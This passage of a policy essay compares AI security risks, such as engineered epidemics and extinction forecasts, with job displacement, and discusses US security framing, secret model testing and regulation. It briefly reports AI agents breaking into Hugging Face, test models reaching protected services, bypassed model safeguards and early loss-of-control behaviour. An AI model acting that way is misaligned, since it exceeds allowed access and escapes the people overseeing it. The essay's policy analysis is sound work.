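The two values for a death are the limits that the FAA tells analysts to test. Switching between them never changes which total is larger, but changing the death toll can. The two totals are equal if the epidemic kills about 490,000 people. The experts estimated the chance of an epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people. The example uses the smallest death toll that would count, so $17 billion is too low for that probability.

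The job figure also treats the loss of a million jobs as certain. If the chance were only 20%, the expected loss would be $17 billion, the same as for the epidemic. Goldman Sachs estimates that AI currently results in about 190,000 fewer American jobs a year. At $84,000 each, that would cost $16 billion. Even that is probably too high, since much of the effect comes from employers hiring fewer young people, who have not yet built long careers.

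Luca Righetti calculated the epidemic risk in more detail for GovAI. He estimated how many people have relevant training, how many of them could make a virus, how many would try, how many the authorities would stop, how often an attack would start an epidemic, and how many people would then die. His central estimate was 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. He estimated that if AI helped with both laboratory work and planning, expected deaths from lone attackers would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. He put the cost of this increase at about $100 billion a year, slightly more than the cost of the million lost jobs.

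Righetti's estimate of 14,000 deaths has a range of 1,200 to 305,000. At $14.2 million each, deaths in that range would cost between $17 billion and $4.3 trillion a year. An expected loss is an average, and with a range this lopsided the average is usually well above the middle estimate, so 14,000 may be too low even if all his assumptions are right. The summary on GovAI's website gives fewer expected deaths, about 10,000, but a higher cost, $120 billion. Those figures work out to about $12 million per death, compared with about $8 million in the full report.

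### What the sums leave out

The example counts only deaths from the epidemic, although job loss can also shorten lives. Assuming that 3 in 1,000 workers would normally die in a year, displacing a million would cause 1,500 to 3,000 extra deaths in the first year if death rates rose as much as Sullivan and von Wachter found among long-serving men who lost their jobs. Valued at $14.2 million each, those deaths would cost $21 billion to $43 billion, more than the added epidemic risk in the first version of the example. This is probably an upper estimate, because most workers displaced by AI will be in different circumstances from those men.

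Counting only lost pay also leaves out harm to health and families. The Scholars Strategy Network's *The Human Downsides of Job Loss in Good Times and Bad* reports that displaced workers with chronic illnesses go to the doctor less often, and that their children are more likely to repeat a school year. In Canada, children who were 11 to 14 when their fathers lost a job earned 9% less as young adults.

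The example's estimate of the epidemic's harm leaves out illness among survivors and economic damage. It also applies an American value of life to deaths that could happen anywhere. Poorer countries usually use lower values because people with less money can pay less to avoid a risk, but many people object to treating poorer people's lives as worth less.

When an employer replaces a bookkeeper with software, part of the bookkeeper's lost pay becomes profit for the owners or lower prices for customers. The $84 billion is therefore the harm to workers, and the net cost to the country could be much smaller. An epidemic produces no comparable transfer, but AI could also speed up vaccine development, and a full account would subtract the deaths prevented.

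Total losses don't show who bears them. In a total, an $84,000 loss to one worker counts the same as a loss of 84 cents to each of 100,000 shareholders, although only the worker might lose a home.

Expected loss also leaves out how hard a harm is to absorb or reverse. Valued at $14.2 million a death, an epidemic that killed 100,000 people would be a $1.4 trillion loss. A 1.2% annual chance of that epidemic has the same expected loss as a certain loss of $17 billion a year, which a large economy could survive. People buy fire insurance for more than their expected loss because they would rather pay a known amount than risk ruin. Deaths also cannot be reversed, whereas a government can give displaced workers money after they lose their jobs.

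The two totals also cover different periods. The epidemic risk continues each year until someone reduces it, while the job losses in the example happen once. At 1.5% a year, the chance of at least one such epidemic in a decade is about 14%, compared with 3% at the original rate. Ten years of the added risk would cost $170 billion, about twice as much as the million lost jobs. But if AI displaced another million workers every year, the job losses would cost $840 billion over the decade.

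Security and economic harms can cause each other. Covid-19 killed millions of people and put millions out of work. Mass unemployment would reduce tax revenue, leaving less money for hospitals and cyber defence. Adding separate estimates of the two risks misses cases where one disaster makes the other worse.

The evidence is also uneven. Davis and von Wachter's figure comes from workers' records, while the epidemic probabilities come from opinion surveys. But those workers lost their jobs before modern AI existed, and economists still disagree about how many jobs AI is eliminating. Some security harms are also recorded. In 2025, victims reported $893 million in losses to the FBI from cybercrime involving AI, about 1% of the cost of the million lost jobs.

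### An international review and a survey of leaders

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) brings together the evidence on security and economic risks, with the help of more than 100 experts. The governments at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit commissioned the series. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated an adviser, but the experts decided what to write.

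The review groups risks by cause into malicious use, such as cyberattacks; malfunctions, such as misleading answers; and systemic risks, such as effects on jobs. This grouping does not show which risk is largest. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* notes that the review also makes no policy recommendations.

Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* says the report found mixed effects on jobs so far, with less demand for writing and translation but more for skills such as machine-learning programming. The report also found that opinions on the likelihood of loss of control varied widely and that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant behaviour. It came out in February 2026, five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

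The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* ranks 33 risks, from extreme weather to war, using a survey of more than 1,300 leaders and experts. It ranks the risks for 2026 by how many respondents selected each one, and those for the next two and ten years by how severe respondents expected each to be.

| Risk | 2026 | Next two years | Next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic downturn | 6th (5% of respondents) | Outside the top ten | Outside the top ten |
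| Adverse outcomes of AI | 8th (4%) | 30th | 5th |
| Cyber insecurity | 9th (3%) | 6th | 8th |
| Inequality | 10th (3%) | 7th | 7th |

Arab News' *Geoeconomic confrontation tops global risks in 2026* (2026) reports that AI rose from 30th to 5th place between the two longer periods. This was the largest rise of any risk, and it suggests that respondents expected serious harm from AI later rather than soon. The differences for 2026 are tiny, since 1% of the sample is about 13 people.

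The survey does not show whether weapons or job losses are the greater danger from AI. The category "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" could include both, while inequality and cyber insecurity also have causes unrelated to AI. A high rank shows that respondents were worried about a risk, but they did not have to estimate its probability or cost.

### Forecasts of catastrophe

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had subject experts and superforecasters estimate the chance of global disasters and try to persuade one another. It defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), an economics paper, uses the tournament's results.

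The groups differed far more on some specific causes. For extinction from an engineered pathogen, the median estimate was 1% among experts on biological risk but 0.01% among superforecasters, according to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, an essay on the tournament. If both estimates are multiplied by the same number of deaths, the expected losses differ a hundredfold.

Both groups' forecasts are open to doubt. People who think a danger is large are more likely to spend a career studying it, so experts as a group could be too pessimistic. Superforecasters earned their reputations on questions that were settled within a few months or years, and nobody has a track record of predicting events as far off as 2100.

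*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a "concerned" group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 25% and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%. Averaging the two would give about 12.5%, an estimate neither group holds.

### How much should a country spend to prevent extinction?

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, turned such probabilities into a budget. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, imagined a typical American choosing between consuming income now and spending it to reduce the chance that AI kills everyone. In simplified form, his rule for the best amount is:

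spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones first used a cautious value of 0.01. He set the risk at 1% over two decades and valued an average American's remaining life at $10 million, about 180 times yearly consumption per person. Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 by 180 gives 0.018, so the country should spend about 1.8% of its income to reduce the risk.

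Jones's full model gives a much higher figure. His main version assumes a 1% chance of extinction over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The optimal spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. With American GDP at about $85,000 per person, that is about $13,000 per person each year.

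Jones also ran ten million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. In 33% of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. None of these results depends on the welfare of future generations. Counting one future generation as large as today's population would raise the main figure from 15.8% to 29.5%.

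Jones checks these numbers against the Covid-19 pandemic. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by limiting economic activity during the pandemic, and the disease had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. He argues that a rich country has therefore already accepted a large cost to avoid a smaller risk than the one he assumes, though he does not claim that 4% was the right amount.

The result depends heavily on that assumed risk. If Jones's other inputs stay the same, optimal spending falls to zero once the ten-year risk is below roughly 0.3%. In a study that Lohn cites, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. Spread evenly over the rest of the century, that is about 0.05% a decade, so optimal spending in Jones's model would be zero. But in a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, which would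 justify spending more than his main figure. Jones told Gilson (2026) in an interview for Stanford's business school that he could not give an exact figure.

The calculation also cannot show whether preventing extinction deserves more money than addressing job loss. Jones's model contains one typical person, so it leaves out cases where some people become poorer while others become richer. His own assumptions suggest that this omission matters, because they make an extra dollar worth 100 times as much to someone who consumes $30,000 a year as to someone who consumes $300,000.

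His earlier work, by contrast, found that people might accept quite large risks to get AI if it also reduced deaths from other causes. The newer paper assumes AI will be developed and covers only how much to spend on making it safer.

### The case for putting security first

As in the flood example, very rare disasters can account for most of the expected loss. The forecasters put the chance of extinction at 0.38%, which for about 8.2 billion people comes to 31 million expected deaths. That is about 400,000 a year until 2100, more than 300 times the 1,200 in the epidemic example. Losses from job displacement are limited by the number of workers and by what each could earn in a career.

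In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which governments already use for road safety, supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes than governments do. Their argument does not require unusual moral views. Longtermists, who give great weight to people who will live in the distant future, have often argued for preventing catastrophes for those people's sake. Shulman and Thornley object that this reasoning would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now, which a democracy could not accept.

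Timing strengthens the case. A government can raise unemployment benefits after layoffs begin, but checks on DNA orders cannot prevent an attack that has already happened. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. The Federation of American Scientists suggests asking whether evidence about a risk will arrive in time for officials to change course. Job figures come out every month, but officials might not get the clearest evidence of an epidemic risk until an epidemic has begun.

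Some economic protection also has to come early, so the difference in timing is smaller than it first appears. A state cannot quickly build a system for paying millions of new claims, and graduates who miss their first jobs cannot start their careers again.

The larger weakness is that the result depends on a probability nobody can check. If the chance of extinction were 0.0038% instead of 0.38%, the expected deaths would fall by 99%. Anyone can make a danger dominate the calculation by imagining a terrible enough version of it. Two writers in Breakthrough Journal, both long sceptical of predictions of environmental catastrophe, argue that the debate focuses too much on far-fetched routes to extinction. They would rather examine how people might use AI in plausible disasters, such as a nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions but left survivors. This approach would still put a security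 risk first, but analysts could study that risk step by step.

Comparing the worst epidemic with only moderate job losses biases the comparison towards security risks, because economic harm has worst cases too. In Acemoglu's worst case, unemployment triples to about 12%, which would put roughly 14 million more Americans out of work. If each lost 2.8 years of a $60,000 salary, as in a mass layoff during a recession, the total would be about $2.3 trillion. A 10% chance of that is an expected loss of $230 billion.

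The size of a risk is also a poor guide to where to spend additional money. Suppose one $1 billion programme reduces a very large risk by a ten-thousandth, while another halves a small risk. The second might prevent more harm. Jones's rule therefore includes effectiveness as well as risk, but effectiveness is the input with the least evidence behind it.

### The case for putting economic harm first

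People who would prioritise job losses can point out that some displacement is almost certain, while an AI-enabled epidemic may never happen. Researchers can also count workers, track their pay, and find out whether a training programme helped. A government that funds a programme to prevent a rare attack may never learn whether it worked, because it would expect years without an attack anyway.

A harm that is easier to measure is not necessarily larger. The claim that economic harm is already measurable is also stronger for job loss in general than for job loss caused by AI, because the measured effect of AI on jobs is still modest and disputed.

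That uncertainty matters less for some policies than for others. Unemployment insurance helps people whether they lose their jobs to AI or to a recession, so it is useful even if forecasts about AI prove too gloomy. A tax on automation would be harder to justify without better evidence of what is causing job losses. Similarly, in security, disease monitoring helps against natural outbreaks too, but restrictions on biology models make sense only if those models add to the danger.

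Expectations about the technology also affect which case seems stronger. The Federation of American Scientists describes three common views. Some people think current AI is overhyped and fear fraud and wasted investment. Others expect a powerful but normal technology that spreads gradually, as electricity did. A third group expects systems that could escape human control. People who expect gradual change can reasonably concentrate on workers and institutions, while the third group would consider monthly job figures almost irrelevant.

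### Do catastrophe probabilities tell us anything?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not use these estimates at all. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, but no earlier event resembles extinction caused by AI. Scientists can sometimes calculate the chance of something new from a well-tested theory, but there is no such theory of how an advanced AI system would behave. They argue that without comparable events or a well-tested theory, an estimate lacks the justification that government policy needs.

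*Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities*, an essay whose author generally favours putting numbers on uncertainty, argues that the chance that a bridge will collapse and the chance that AI will destroy humanity are different kinds of estimate, even if both are expressed as percentages. *Dark Speculation* (2025) raises the more basic problem that nobody can list all the ways frontier AI might cause a disaster, so a sum over the possible events omits an unknown number of them.

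These objections are strongest when a precise-looking figure rests on a guess. The $17 billion in the epidemic example depends on a 1.5% figure that experts produced by imagining the consequences of a test score.

Supporters of estimates reply that refusing to estimate also sets a priority. Suppose a finance ministry has $10 billion to divide between disease prevention and support for workers. If it leaves epidemics out because their probability is unknown, it has in practice treated that probability as zero, while giving them most of the money because they sound frightening treats it as high. An explicit estimate at least lets other people see the assumption and challenge it. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, from a forum for people interested in effective charity, adds that numbers are clearer than words such as "unlikely" and let people track which forecasters turn out to be right.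 Such a record takes much longer to build for events that may never happen.

Lohn, who works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, would keep the estimates but report ignorance separately. He imagines a six-sided die with three visible faces, one with a star and two blank. The evidence guarantees only one star and allows up to four, although the visible faces alone might suggest a 1 in 3 chance of rolling a star. Lohn calls the guaranteed share, 1 in 6, "belief", and the largest share the evidence allows, 4 in 6, "plausibility".

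Lohn then asks what an expert means by a 25% chance of catastrophe. The expert might have strong evidence, with 25% of it pointing to catastrophe and 75% against. Or the expert might know almost nothing, with 0.1% pointing to catastrophe, 0.3% against and the other 99.6% unknown. Both cases produce a 25% estimate because the known evidence is three to one against catastrophe. An official should treat them differently, since research could quickly change the estimate in the second case. Lohn therefore wants officials to ask how strong the evidence is for and against a risk.

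*Dark Speculation* proposes a method closer to insurance underwriting. The first step is to write detailed stories of possible disasters, and the second is to assign each a probability and a loss. Repeating the process can reveal events that nobody had considered. The results would still rest on judgement, but critics could challenge a particular step instead of a single probability for the end of the world. The method could cover mass unemployment as easily as an epidemic.

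Some decisions need only a rough probability. Suppose a programme to check DNA orders costs $1 billion a year and would halve the risk of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. If preventing a death is valued at $14.2 million, the programme is worth its cost when the yearly chance of the epidemic is above 0.14%. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the median forecaster's estimate of 0.3% would justify the programme, but a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less and would have reason to reject it. An official would need to decide only whether the true figure was probably above 0.14%, not whether it was 0.3% or 1%.

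## What the security framing changes in practice

A security framing changes what officials do even when nobody has settled how large each risk is. It can make delay look dangerous, keep safety test results from the public, and give some users access to a model before others. It also directs money and staff towards harms caused by an enemy. Each effect has benefits and drawbacks, and some people now want governments to treat mass unemployment as a security issue too.

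### When slowing down becomes the danger

A developer that takes more time can reduce the risk of an AI accident, but it increases the risk that a rival will build powerful AI first. Jay Clayton, the head of Trump's Super Intelligence Force, treats the second risk as the main one. He said that "the risk of not being first is high" and that being first would better enable the country to address AI's other risks, Khaleej Times reports. A few days earlier he had rejected a pause, arguing that other countries would carry on without the United States, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

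AI companies had made similar arguments in early 2025, when the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. Abiri (2025) examines their submissions in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" and said that state AI laws could undermine national security. It proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google also cited national security in asking for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic asked the government to remove "regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid AI deployment".

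The security argument can support almost any request. Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence* (2025) reports that OpenAI wanted permission to train models on copyrighted work and warned that without it "the race for AI is effectively over". A court might otherwise weigh authors' rights against public benefit, but the comparison with China makes a ruling for the authors look like a national defeat.

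As well as requests for fewer rules, the submissions included calls from Anthropic and OpenAI for federal agencies to become better at assessing powerful models for security risks. A security framing can therefore lead a company to oppose state laws and support federal testing in the same document.

### Does a race require weaker rules?

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the argument that a country should drop safety rules to win the AI race. The argument depends on three assumptions: that a technological lead lasts, that safety rules slow developers down considerably, and that being ahead without those rules makes a country safer.

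He disputes all three. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a few months' lead gained by skipping tests may soon disappear. He argues that clear rules can encourage investment, though he acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. He also expects weaker oversight to spread dangerous abilities to the adversaries the race is supposed to defeat.

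The gap is his best evidence against a lasting lead, but people who favour racing can use it too, since a small lead is easier to lose. In AISI's tests, the best open-weight models, several of them Chinese, were four to seven months behind closed models at hacking. If that were America's whole lead over China, a 30-day review before release would use up roughly a seventh to a quarter of it. The lead would shrink only once, because the developer could build its next model while the government tested the current one. Amodei has suggested a wait before a new model could help build its successor. That would reduce the lead more, because the delay would recur with every generation.

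China still regulates AI. According to Abiri, its 2023 measures on generative AI removed a proposed requirement for every service to get a licence in advance, and Reuters called the result "far less onerous" than the draft. Developers still had to register their algorithms and undergo security assessments. This shows that a government can regulate AI while racing to develop it, although much of the oversight concerns political content and so is not evidence that China tests for weapons risks.

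Racing can also provoke the rival. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and two co-authors warned that a Manhattan Project for superintelligence could lead China to strike first. They expected the fear of sabotage to restrain both sides, much as the fear of retaliation restrains nuclear powers. According to Semafor, RAND researchers replied that AI work is hard to disable because cloud computing spreads it across many sites, and that rivals would struggle to tell how far a secret project had progressed.

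The most persuasive reply to Abiri is that a country can try to stay ahead without abandoning safety rules. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told Congress in 2025 that America should keep advanced chips from China and invest in security testing, according to IT Brew's *Anthropic co-founder makes case for proliferation of AI systems* (2025). Export controls, if they work, slow the rival without removing checks at home. McGuire, in *The Coming AI Backlash*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, wants domestic safety rules, broad sharing of AI's economic gains, and the largest possible lead over China.

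That combination makes cooperation harder. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* objects that when American companies describe AI as more dangerous, they strengthen the case for denying it to China. Chinese officials may then conclude that the companies are part of an American security project, and treat proposed safety standards as a way to keep China out. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, Trump said on 29 September that he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI. His government had announced regular talks with China on the subject four days earlier.

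### Control and racing collide

In June and July 2026, the American government tried to control frontier models and speed up their development at the same time. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group at Georgia Tech, describes the result as a collision between two stories about AI. In one, AI could escape human control, so developers should slow down. In the other, AI is a contest with China, so they should speed up.

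Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, praised light regulation and offered developers a voluntary review. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the ban on 30 June.

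Rules meant to keep technology from adversaries had therefore cut off American customers as well. Chinese developers released strong open-weight models that no American order could suspend. On 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models, and more than 100 companies signed it. Two days later, 1,324 employees of AI companies signed another letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development.

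The Internet Governance Project considers it incoherent to seek global cooperation while shutting China out of chips and models. This criticism applies more strongly to Anthropic's overall position than to the letter, which asked for tools that would work internationally. A person can want every country to slow down and still oppose slowing down alone. But a joint slowdown would require each side to check that the other had slowed down too, and neither currently has a way to do that.

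### Tests that outsiders cannot check

There are good reasons to keep parts of a cyber test secret. A published list of tasks could show attackers which weaknesses to look for, and a developer could train its model to do well, or deliberately badly, on those tasks. Disclosure could also endanger a source who told officials about a threat.

But secrecy also hides mistakes. A faulty test can deprive customers of a useful, harmless model or falsely reassure the public about a dangerous one. Outside scientists can't correct the error without knowing how officials reached the result. AISI, by contrast, disclosed that a setup mistake in its Zero Energy test had let models reach protected services, so readers could take it into account when interpreting the results.

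The Fable 5 ban shows how little outsiders may learn about a security decision. According to The Cairo Review, Anthropic understood that the government had found a way around the model's safeguards but received no specifics or evidence. Public reports suggested that Amazon's cloud business had alerted officials. Anthropic said the flaw was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. The magazine concluded that cloud providers, AI companies, intelligence agencies and White House officials had improvised the decision. Nobody outside that group could tell whether the government had prevented an attack or overreacted to a minor flaw.

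In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, Louise Marie Hurel of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, compares the American order with the EU's AI Act. The Act also lets officials demand information about a general-purpose model and test it, but it sets out those powers publicly, in Articles 91 and 92. Under the American order, a classified threshold determines which models qualify for early government review.

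A published law does not guarantee a good test. Under the EU's code of practice, developers should give evaluators "appropriate access", but the code does not define the term. Some companies are also reluctant to open their models to the EU's AI Office because it is their regulator. Still, a company that disagrees with the office can argue about the wording of the law. The Internet Governance Project reports that critics of the American process, by contrast, described reviews with no written standards and no appeal.

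Officials could keep the test questions secret and publish almost everything else about the review process. They could say what kinds of ability trigger a review, who decides, how long that may take, and how a developer can challenge the decision. None of this would help an attacker break into a network. Publishing it would also let Congress ask whether a 30-day preview is as long as testers need or, as RUSI wonders, just the period the parties could agree on.

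### Who gets a new model first

AI companies have given some users early access to models without government direction. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 because it feared that people would use the model for propaganda. Staged release gives researchers time to find problems before millions of people have access, and gives defenders a head start. Hurel accepts these advantages but is concerned about who decides which users go first and whether those left out can object.

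She describes three consequences. The first, fragmentation, comes from each company setting its own levels of access. A security researcher may be a trusted user at one company and an ordinary customer at another, without knowing what either has switched off. Two researchers can then reach different conclusions about a model only because one had a more restricted version.

When the US government barred foreigners from Anthropic's models, allied governments and businesses lost access overnight. European officials were already promoting home-grown AI, and British companies including BAE Systems were planning a "fully sovereign" frontier model. Countries that cannot afford their own can use Chinese open-weight models instead. Singapore's national programme, for example, builds on Alibaba's Qwen. The US restriction was intended to keep powerful AI away from China, but it could give Chinese companies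 more customers.

*The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), from the University of Cambridge's Bennett School, argues that the arms-race metaphor particularly harms these "middle powers" by making AI policy look like a choice between two sides. A country's economic security depends more on its own networks, energy supply and access to specialised parts, many of which have only a few manufacturers. American and Chinese companies are competing for market share, but that does not mean their countries can gain only at each other's expense.

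RUSI considers the more serious danger to be capture, meaning that the government can shape what companies build and sell. A developer that wants defence contracts has a strong reason to offer officials early access, even if doing so is legally voluntary. A developer that the Pentagon has just labelled a supply-chain risk is even less able to refuse. Because each company negotiates alone, officials can get a concession from one and then expect it from the rest.

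Companies could cite common published standards when an official asked for more. The standards would not remove the pressure, and a government that controls contracts and exports could still ignore them. Hurel accepts that standards bodies are slow, so she suggests agreeing on a minimum now, including the criteria for starting a review and for becoming a trusted partner, and leaving formal standards for later.

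RUSI also warns that attention to frontier models can distract organisations from ordinary weaknesses such as poor login controls. The attacks with ARTEX support this concern, since they worked especially well against neglected systems and did not need the newest American models.

### Harms without an owner

Describing a subject in security terms can bring it money, specialist staff and bipartisan support, all of which frontier testing needs. The effect of this language on other subjects is easier to see in a new body's agenda than in anyone's stated beliefs.

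At its first meeting, the Super Intelligence Force created committees on incident reporting and response, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement and accountability. It also arranged a study of AI risks with experts including Nobel laureates, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. The article mentions no committee on jobs. The study could still cover jobs, but none of the committees listed would be responsible for acting on those findings.

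Clayton has said that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with harms from AI. These laws help a customer whose software is defective or whose supplier lied about it, but not a bookkeeper who loses her job because her employer bought software that does it properly.

The Mint opinion article *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind* calls the force's work on threats a fine starting place but recommends equal attention to displaced workers, more money for community colleges, and planning for several possible levels of disruption. This would make someone responsible for addressing worker displacement without requiring anyone to predict exactly how many jobs AI will eliminate.

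*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends that officials act on dangerous capabilities when tests reveal them, but activate labour policies only after AI has measurably affected jobs and wages. It notes that expanding unemployment insurance and retraining can take years of legislation and administration, so those programmes would have to be designed well before layoffs begin.

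It is hard to prove that attention to security caused the neglect of workers. American labour agencies had little power over employers' use of AI even under Biden, before the security framing became dominant. Some politicians attend to both security and jobs. Semafor's *Sen. Warner says job disruptions from AI are a ‘hair on fire’* reports that Senator Mark Warner called Mythos's hacking ability a "holy heck" moment in the same interview in which he warned about jobs. Labour issues also attract some cross-party support, since Warner's bill on reporting AI layoffs has a Republican co-sponsor. Workers' main disadvantage may be that no agency already has the power to act for them.

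### Calling mass unemployment a security threat

One response is to treat job loss as a security problem too. The American Mind, a conservative magazine, urges policymakers to stop treating AI as a purely economic or geopolitical matter, because automation could cause unrest. *Superintelligence Strategy* lists automation among the threats to political stability and warns that retraining may not keep up with it.

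Supporters of the security framing describe several ways unemployment could endanger a state. Small Wars Journal (2025) draws on research into "elite overproduction", when far more people expect elite positions than can have them. Frustrated graduates may then lead revolts by poorer people. The journal cites an estimate that about 75% of past societies in such trouble suffered some form of political collapse. That figure depends on which societies historians chose and how they defined collapse, so it is not the probability that AI will cause a collapse in America.

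A foreign government could also exploit anger over lost jobs. RAND ran seven two-hour games between June 2025 and April 2026, in which players acted as American officials. *Infinite Potential* describes the scenario, in which China spread propaganda about AI and job losses before physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to distinguish protest from foreign interference quickly enough to respond. RAND recommends treating public trust as a national-security priority, partly by supporting retraining. The games reveal problems in the government's response, but RAND wrote the scenario, so they are not evidence that China would behave this way or that layoffs would lead to violence.

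Congress has approved social spending on security grounds before. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, Congress passed the National Defense Education Act of 1958, which paid for student loans and the teaching of science and languages. Many of the students who benefited never worked in defence. A similar law could pay for retraining or wage insurance, and might win votes from legislators who would reject the same spending if it were presented as welfare.

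The 1958 law also screened student borrowers as possible security threats, requiring them to swear loyalty and to declare that they did not support subversive organisations. Several universities refused to take part, and Congress repealed the declaration in 1962.

The security framing could also change how a government treats unemployed people. A government that aims to protect workers can measure success by whether they find good jobs or keep their homes, but one that aims to prevent unrest might succeed by monitoring protest groups and restricting what people say online. Small Wars Journal's *The Grievance Economy* (2026) reports that when some discouraged young people in China described themselves as "rat people" who spent most of the day in bed, the government censored the image rather than addressing its causes.

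Surveillance may also add to the anger it is meant to contain. Futurism describes a paper in which the political scientist Yannick Veilleux-Lepage argues that AI creates conditions historically associated with political violence. The grievances he lists include surveillance by corporate security firms and data centres that companies build without local consent.

Emergency powers could weaken workers' bargaining position. American presidents can already ask a court to suspend a strike or lockout that endangers national health or safety. In 2002, George W. Bush used this power to reopen West Coast ports during a dispute that was partly about new technology. If governments regarded rapid automation as essential to national strength, they would have a stronger reason to intervene against workers who resisted it. Collective bargaining can still give workers a say over automation. *The Grievance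 Economy* points to a 2025 contract covering 45,000 dockworkers that requires union approval before ports buy automated equipment. It recommends similar rights in other industries, and recommends that company boards disclose how their AI decisions affect staff.

Bargaining may become more important as AI improves. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that governments respond to citizens partly because they depend on citizens' work and taxes. If most revenue came from AI companies instead, governments might have less reason to listen, as in some states that live on oil income. jesswhittles, in *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, therefore thinks people discussing AI and jobs pay too little attention to the risk of people losing all power over their future. This is a serious reason to worry about displacement, but also to be cautious about emergency powers, which would move decisions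 further from the people who had lost influence.

A security framing also leaves open which workers benefit. JPMorganChase's *Working to Win* (2025) calls America's workforce problem a national-security threat, but the problem it describes is a shortage of skilled people for industries such as defence and energy. Programmes based on that view might train electricians and shipbuilders while doing little for a 58-year-old copywriter who cannot relocate.

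The security framing would not settle how to share AI's gains, either. In *On AI*, former White House economic adviser Sperling (2026) objects that many proposals would give every citizen a payment while accepting permanently high unemployment. He wants full employment to be the goal. According to Brookings (2026), Senator Mark Kelly also wants a plan that starts with workers. He cited estimates of 12 million unemployed Americans by about 2030 but admitted that nobody knew. Voters could agree with either man about whether a threat exists and still disagree with him about taxes or public jobs. That debate becomes harder if officials present one plan as necessary for survival.

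### Ordinary regulation for all these harms

Governments could regulate AI's cyber and biological risks more like those of other dangerous technologies, instead of treating job loss as a security issue. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI fits existing methods for safety-critical systems, whether or not it replaces human labour. Developers would state what a system is for, show that it meets a published limit on risk, and face penalties if it does not. Other agencies could handle employment through labour law, competition law and taxes. The Bennett School would add public procurement, which lets governments favour uses of AI that serve the domestic economy.

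The Internet Governance Project would rely more on markets. It sees AI as one part of a global digital economy and thinks costs and customers already restrain developers. This view is a useful check on exaggerated forecasts but a weak answer to biological weapons, because the victims of an attack are not customers who can switch to a safer product.

Clayton compares AI to aviation, where the government promoted both the industry and safety. That comparison supports stronger rules than Trump's voluntary system. U.S. airlines cannot carry passengers in a new type of airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration has certified its design, and they still compete and make money.

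Defenders of ordinary regulation argue that governments can write emergency steps into it, in response to the objection that it takes too long when a model could help someone attack a hospital next week. In January 2024, the US aviation regulator grounded 171 Boeing airliners the day after a panel blew out of one in flight. It used existing powers, specified the aircraft, and told airlines which inspections to complete before flying them again. An AI law could similarly let officials suspend a model for a few days, provided they gave a judge their evidence, in private if necessary, and had to lift the order if they could not justify it. Labour law can also work quickly. Some American unemployment benefits last longer once a state's unemployment rate passes a set level, without a new vote.

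The aviation comparison has limits, because nobody can recall an open-weight model the way an airline can ground a faulty aircraft, and an American regulator cannot inspect a Chinese military laboratory. Governments will still need intelligence agencies and secret information for threats like these. An ordinary law can set the conditions for using them, but it cannot make other countries do the same.
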